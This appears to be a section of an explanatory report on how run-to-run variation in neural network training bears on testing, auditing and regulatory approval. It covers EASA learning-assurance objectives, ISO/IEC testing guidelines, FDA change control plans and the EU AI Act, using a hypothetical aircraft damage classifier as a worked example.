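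If the average probability were 0.44 instead, a single model would get the photograph right 27% of the time and the group of five only 9%. Averaging makes the answer more consistent whether or not it is correct. It also multiplies the compute needed to train and use the model by $k$. Averaging the weights instead would avoid the extra compute during use, but it can produce a useless network if a loss barrier separates the models.

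### What a tester gains from exact repetition

If a training run repeats exactly, a tester can replay a failure. For example, if the loss jumps at step 40,000, the tester can restart from an earlier checkpoint and inspect the calculation just before the jump. Without exact repetition, the jump might not happen again.

Repeatable training also allows an exact test of changes that should not affect the arithmetic, such as reorganising the code. If even one bit of the result differs, the change did affect it. A system like CertiSum extends this test to changes in the number of GPUs or in how the program divides a batch. Ordinary tests of GPU routines have to allow for rounding differences, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that this tolerance can let incorrect routines pass.

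An audit can check whether published weights came from the published data and code, which would expose secretly added training data. It can't show that the code is correct, because every auditor runs the same code and reproduces any bug exactly, so the weights still match.

Repeating a run with the same seed provides no evidence about any other seed, however many times the run is repeated. Using the same seed also doesn't make it much easier to compare two versions of a program. Once a change affects the arithmetic, the two runs can end up differing about as much as runs with different seeds, so the tester still needs many runs of each version.

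Deterministic routines can make it harder to compare versions. If they double the training time, a budget for 50 runs covers only 25. The tester may then prefer ordinary routines for comparing versions and deterministic ones for debugging, though a failure in an ordinary run might not reappear in a deterministic one. If deterministic routines add only 2% to the training time, the tester can use them for every run, choosing a new seed each time and recording it so that any failure can be replayed.

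## Standards and regulation: approving a model or approving its training

A developer who wants to put a neural network into an aircraft or a medical device usually has to convince a regulator that it is safe. The regulator can judge the trained model by its test results. It can also examine the training process and ask what other runs of the same program would have produced.

### The case for approving only the trained model

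Only one set of weights goes into the product, so it seems reasonable to test only that set. Kolen and Pollack took this view of engineering applications in 1990, because anyone can copy good weights once training has found them. The copies are identical, so passengers never depend on the models that other seeds would have produced.

One rule in European aviation guidance supports this position. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not, for now, accept systems that keep learning in operation. The weights therefore stay fixed after approval.

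As an example, take a classifier that looks for damage in photographs of aircraft. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP Final Report*, the result of a research project for EASA, give 95% accuracy as the target for a system of this kind. Suppose that a model gets 9,600 of 10,000 test images right, and that the developer didn't use those images for training or for choosing the model. The standard error is

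$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0020$$

so the 95% interval for accuracy on similar images runs from about 95.6% to 96.4%. The regulator can be confident that this model meets the target, and the seed doesn't enter the calculation.

The installed model may differ slightly from the trained one because engineers convert it to another format, sometimes use less precise arithmetic, and run it on different hardware. EASA asks applicants to check each conversion, assess the differences between the training and installed platforms, and measure performance on the test set again.

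Other training runs can still show what to test in the approved model. Suppose that ten models trained with different seeds all score about 96% on ordinary photographs but between 60% and 90% on photographs taken in rain. The training data evidently don't determine how well a network handles rain, and the approved model could be anywhere in that range. A tester who sees the spread knows to test the approved model on photographs of wet aircraft, but a tester with only one model might not think of it. D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern with pixelated images.

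### Retraining the approved classifier

According to ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), a developer may have to retrain a model with new data because its predictions typically become less accurate as its behaviour drifts. To isolate the effect of the seed, suppose the developer retrains the damage classifier with the same data and code, changing only the seed. Does the old test result still apply to the retrained model?

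That depends on $\tau$, the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs. Without other information, the best prediction for the new model is the old model's score of 96.0%. The prediction could be wrong because of noise in the old score, because the old model was better or worse than an average run, or because the new one is. In percentage points, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.196^2 + 2\tau^2}$$

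Jordan's estimates of $\tau$ for three other systems give very different answers for the damage classifier, assuming roughly normal distributions:

| Spread between runs as in | $\tau$ (points) | SD of the prediction (points) | Chance that the new model is below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer image classifier, fully trained | 0.033 | 0.20 | under 0.0001% |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.2% |
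| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.08 | 2.95 | 37% |

So test evidence can sometimes transfer from one run to the next. If the training program is as stable as Jordan's image classifier, the old accuracy score is excellent evidence about the new model. But nobody can tell from one model's test score which row of the table applies. To find out, the developer has to train several models, and the regulator then has to consider evidence about the training process.

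Accuracy also misses many differences between models. Summers and Dinneen's 18-layer classifiers disagreed on 4.7% of images, which would be 470 of the 10,000 here. The new model could miss a dent that the old one found. Models from different runs can also differ in robustness and in which harmful requests they refuse. An inspector who had learned where the old model tends to fail would have to learn this again for the new one.

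Someone who wants to approve only trained models can reasonably answer that the new model should be tested too. If the developer already has 10,000 labelled images, the second test takes little work and gives evidence as good as the first. That is probably enough for the damage classifier. But repeating flight trials or a clinical study after every retraining would be very expensive, so the regulator would need a reason to apply the old evidence to the new model. The most direct reason would be a record of repeated training runs whose models behaved alike.

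### Submitting the luckiest model

When testing takes little effort, developers can also easily try many models and submit the best. Suppose that every model from a training program has a true accuracy of 94.8%, just below the 95.0% target, and that test scores also average 94.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs. If the regulator requires only a test score of at least 95.0%, a single model has a 9% chance of passing. A developer who trains and tests 20 models has an 85% chance of getting at least one pass.

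Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which developers compare candidate models on separate validation data and evaluate only one trained model on the test set. They accept that developers may test several models, but warn that this must be "carefully controlled" or it could invalidate the guarantees. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, was a joint project of EASA and the avionics company Daedalean and isn't binding on applicants.

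If the regulator knows how many models the developer tested, it can correct for the selection. To be 95% confident that one model's true accuracy is above 95%, it should require a score of about 95.4% on 10,000 images. For the best of 20 models, the required score rises to about 95.6%. The lucky model in the example would almost certainly have failed to reach either score. The correction fails if the developer reports one model and doesn't disclose the other 19, so the regulator needs a record of every use of the test set. A model retrained after a failed test counts as an additional model in the correction.

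For a stable classifier, the best of the 20 models would score only about 0.3 points above average by luck, and Jordan found that such an advantage mostly disappears on new images. Selection has a larger effect when the models really differ. With the spread of the larger BERT, the best of 20 would have a true accuracy about 3.9 points above average. Submitting that model is legitimate because its users get the better model. However, retraining it with a new seed would lose those 3.9 points on average, so the approved model's result would be a poor guide to how its replacement would perform.

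### International testing standards

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report that gives guidelines for testing AI systems, treats non-determinism as both a characteristic of these systems and a challenge in testing them. It identifies the main challenge as the oracle problem, the difficulty of determining what result a test should produce. It describes several methods for testing systems with this problem, including back-to-back testing, A/B testing and metamorphic testing.

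Back-to-back testing uses another version of the system as a pseudo-oracle. If a tester used the approved damage classifier as the pseudo-oracle for the retrained one, the two might disagree on 470 images, but none of those disagreements would prove that the training code is faulty. A/B testing uses statistics to compare the performance of two systems. It can show that one trained model beats another, but comparing one model from each of two training programs doesn't show which program is better. The guidelines also cover measures of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network's units. Testers have to repeat these measurements after retraining, because the new model's units respond differently to the same images.

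ISO/IEC call a system deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always produce the same outputs and final state. A frozen classifier can meet this definition, and so can a training program with fixed seeds and deterministic GPU routines, even if changing the seed changes its results greatly. Calling a training program deterministic therefore doesn't settle whether one run is enough to test it.

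They also define a false negative, or Type II error, as reporting a failure when the result is really a pass. Statisticians who take correct code as the null hypothesis would call this a false positive, or Type I error. A developer and a regulator who agree on a 5% false-negative rate could therefore have opposite errors in mind.

ISO/IEC began a periodic review of the report in October 2025 and reached the closing stage on 5 March 2026. They still list the 2020 edition as published. As a technical report, it describes the state of the art and gives optional guidelines for testers. A newer technical specification, TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds requirements. Testers choose practices from the general 29119 series on software testing based on the risks of an AI system and of its development and maintenance. If a developer retrains the system regularly, large differences between training runs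 would be a natural risk to include.

### Evidence about training in European aviation

Aviation regulators have long examined how developers produce software as well as how it performs. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer traces each requirement through the design to the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing fails for machine learning, because the requirements specify neither the training process nor the weights. The paper also quotes the EASA and Daedalean report, which calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic".

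EASA's concept paper replaces part of this tracing with what it calls learning assurance. Several of its objectives concern the training process:

| Objective | What EASA asks the applicant to provide |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Requirements for training, including the strategy for initial weights, the hardware and software, and acceptable levels of variance and stability |
| LM-04 | A bound on how much performance could drop on new data |
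| LM-05 | Training curves and results on the validation data |
| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible |
| LM-08 | A check that the model's estimated bias and variance meet the requirements |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the stability of the learning algorithm |
| CM-01 | Version control, change control and reproducibility for the data and other development records |

LM-11 comes closest to requiring applicants to test the effect of a new seed. EASA's suggested method focuses on changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise and wrong labels. It lists random initial weights among other sources of instability that "may also be considered", so an applicant doesn't have to vary them.

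An applicant who changes only the data will probably still see much of the variation that a new seed would cause. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing one bit of one initial weight altered most networks about as much as a new seed did, and replacing a few training images could easily do the same. The applicant might then attribute to the data variation that a new seed alone would have caused. Training a few more models on the original data with new seeds would separate the two effects.

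Reproducibility in LM-07-SL could mean that two runs with the same seed give identical weights, but showing this would provide no evidence about a new seed. EASA's suggested method fits a statistical meaning better. The applicant chooses a type of model simple enough that its results don't vary widely, and estimates the variation by training on different samples of the data.

EASA expects simpler models to vary less, but this doesn't reliably hold for variation between seeds. Summers and Dinneen's linear model hardly varied, but their other networks became more consistent when widened, even though widening made them more complex.

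For LM-08, EASA suggests measuring variance by the spread of the error on the training data. Large networks often get nearly every training example right, so this spread could be close to zero even for models whose outputs differ on hundreds of new images.

The bound in LM-04 could in principle cover retraining. A classic version applies to a network trained on $N$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between its error on the training data and its error in operation is smaller than

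$$\sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the network is. The bound holds for every possible set of weights at once, so it would apply to the retrained damage classifier as well as the approved one. Unfortunately, it is far too loose. With a million training examples, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and a VC dimension of 100,000, which is low for a modern network, the permitted gap is 55 percentage points.

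EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests using bounds from test data in the meantime. These are much tighter, but each applies only to the model that was tested, so an applicant who switches to them gives up the guarantee that would have covered the next training run.

The learning-assurance objectives for training and verifying a model do not set a minimum number of runs or a maximum spread between them. EASA leaves the acceptable levels to the applicant because they depend on the use. If an applicant trained ten models and all ten met the accuracy target, a failure rate of up to 26% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

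EASA's suggested method for CM-01 also leaves out seeds. The records it names are the data sets and the tools used to transform the data. Recording the seeds would take almost no effort, but it wouldn't be enough to recover a lost model. Chang and colleagues' reruns diverged under the same seed when the GPU computation wasn't deterministic, so the developer also has to archive the weights.

### From guidance to aviation rules

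EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but it has already used the paper's first issue in certification. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition tied to its rules for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to show that they meet every applicable objective in that issue.

In November 2025, EASA proposed more general rules in the form of detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to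 more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, where an agent's random actions add to run-to-run variance. A separate industry standard, ED-324, was still in development in mid-2026, with a target date of December.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated" from the data and learning process behind it. This goes too far as a claim about testing, because the 10,000-image test measured the damage classifier's accuracy without any information about its initial weights or data order. But the result was valid only because the developer had kept the test images out of training and model selection. A regulator can't verify that from the weights, so even approving only the frozen model requires examining part of the training process.

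### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also approve a procedure for future retraining before the new model exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, and it issued final guidance on them in December 2024 (FDA, 2024). In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

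Outside such a plan, it can be unclear when a change needs a new submission. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices. *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) reports that some commenters asked for clearer triggers. Retraining with only a new seed is a good test case for any such trigger, because the manufacturer has not changed the data, the code or the intended use, yet every weight in the device may be different.

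Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout the system's life. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Retraining with a new seed doesn't change the purpose, so unplanned retraining of this kind is substantial only if it affects compliance, which the provider can find out only by testing the new model.

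These duties don't apply yet. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that EU lawmakers have moved the start of the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. The European Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of harmonised standards, which give technical detail on how to comply. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which means the rules could take effect before the standards are ready.

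*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that providers update their safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, whenever they retrain a model. Significant changes would require a new evaluation, using a decision rule the provider wrote down beforehand. The paper also suggests that an evaluation might have to separate errors due to noisy data, errors due to the model and variation in the evaluation itself. If a model is trained repeatedly, the provider would also need to include the variation between training runs, as Reveron-Fonseca did for agents in a grid world.

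For the damage classifier, such a rule could allow retraining with a new seed if the new model scores at least 95.4% on fresh images and does no worse than the old one in rain and other difficult conditions. The rule also needs to limit retries. If the developer can keep trying new seeds and testing on the same images until a model passes, a program with a 9% chance of passing on each attempt will need only about 11 tries on average.
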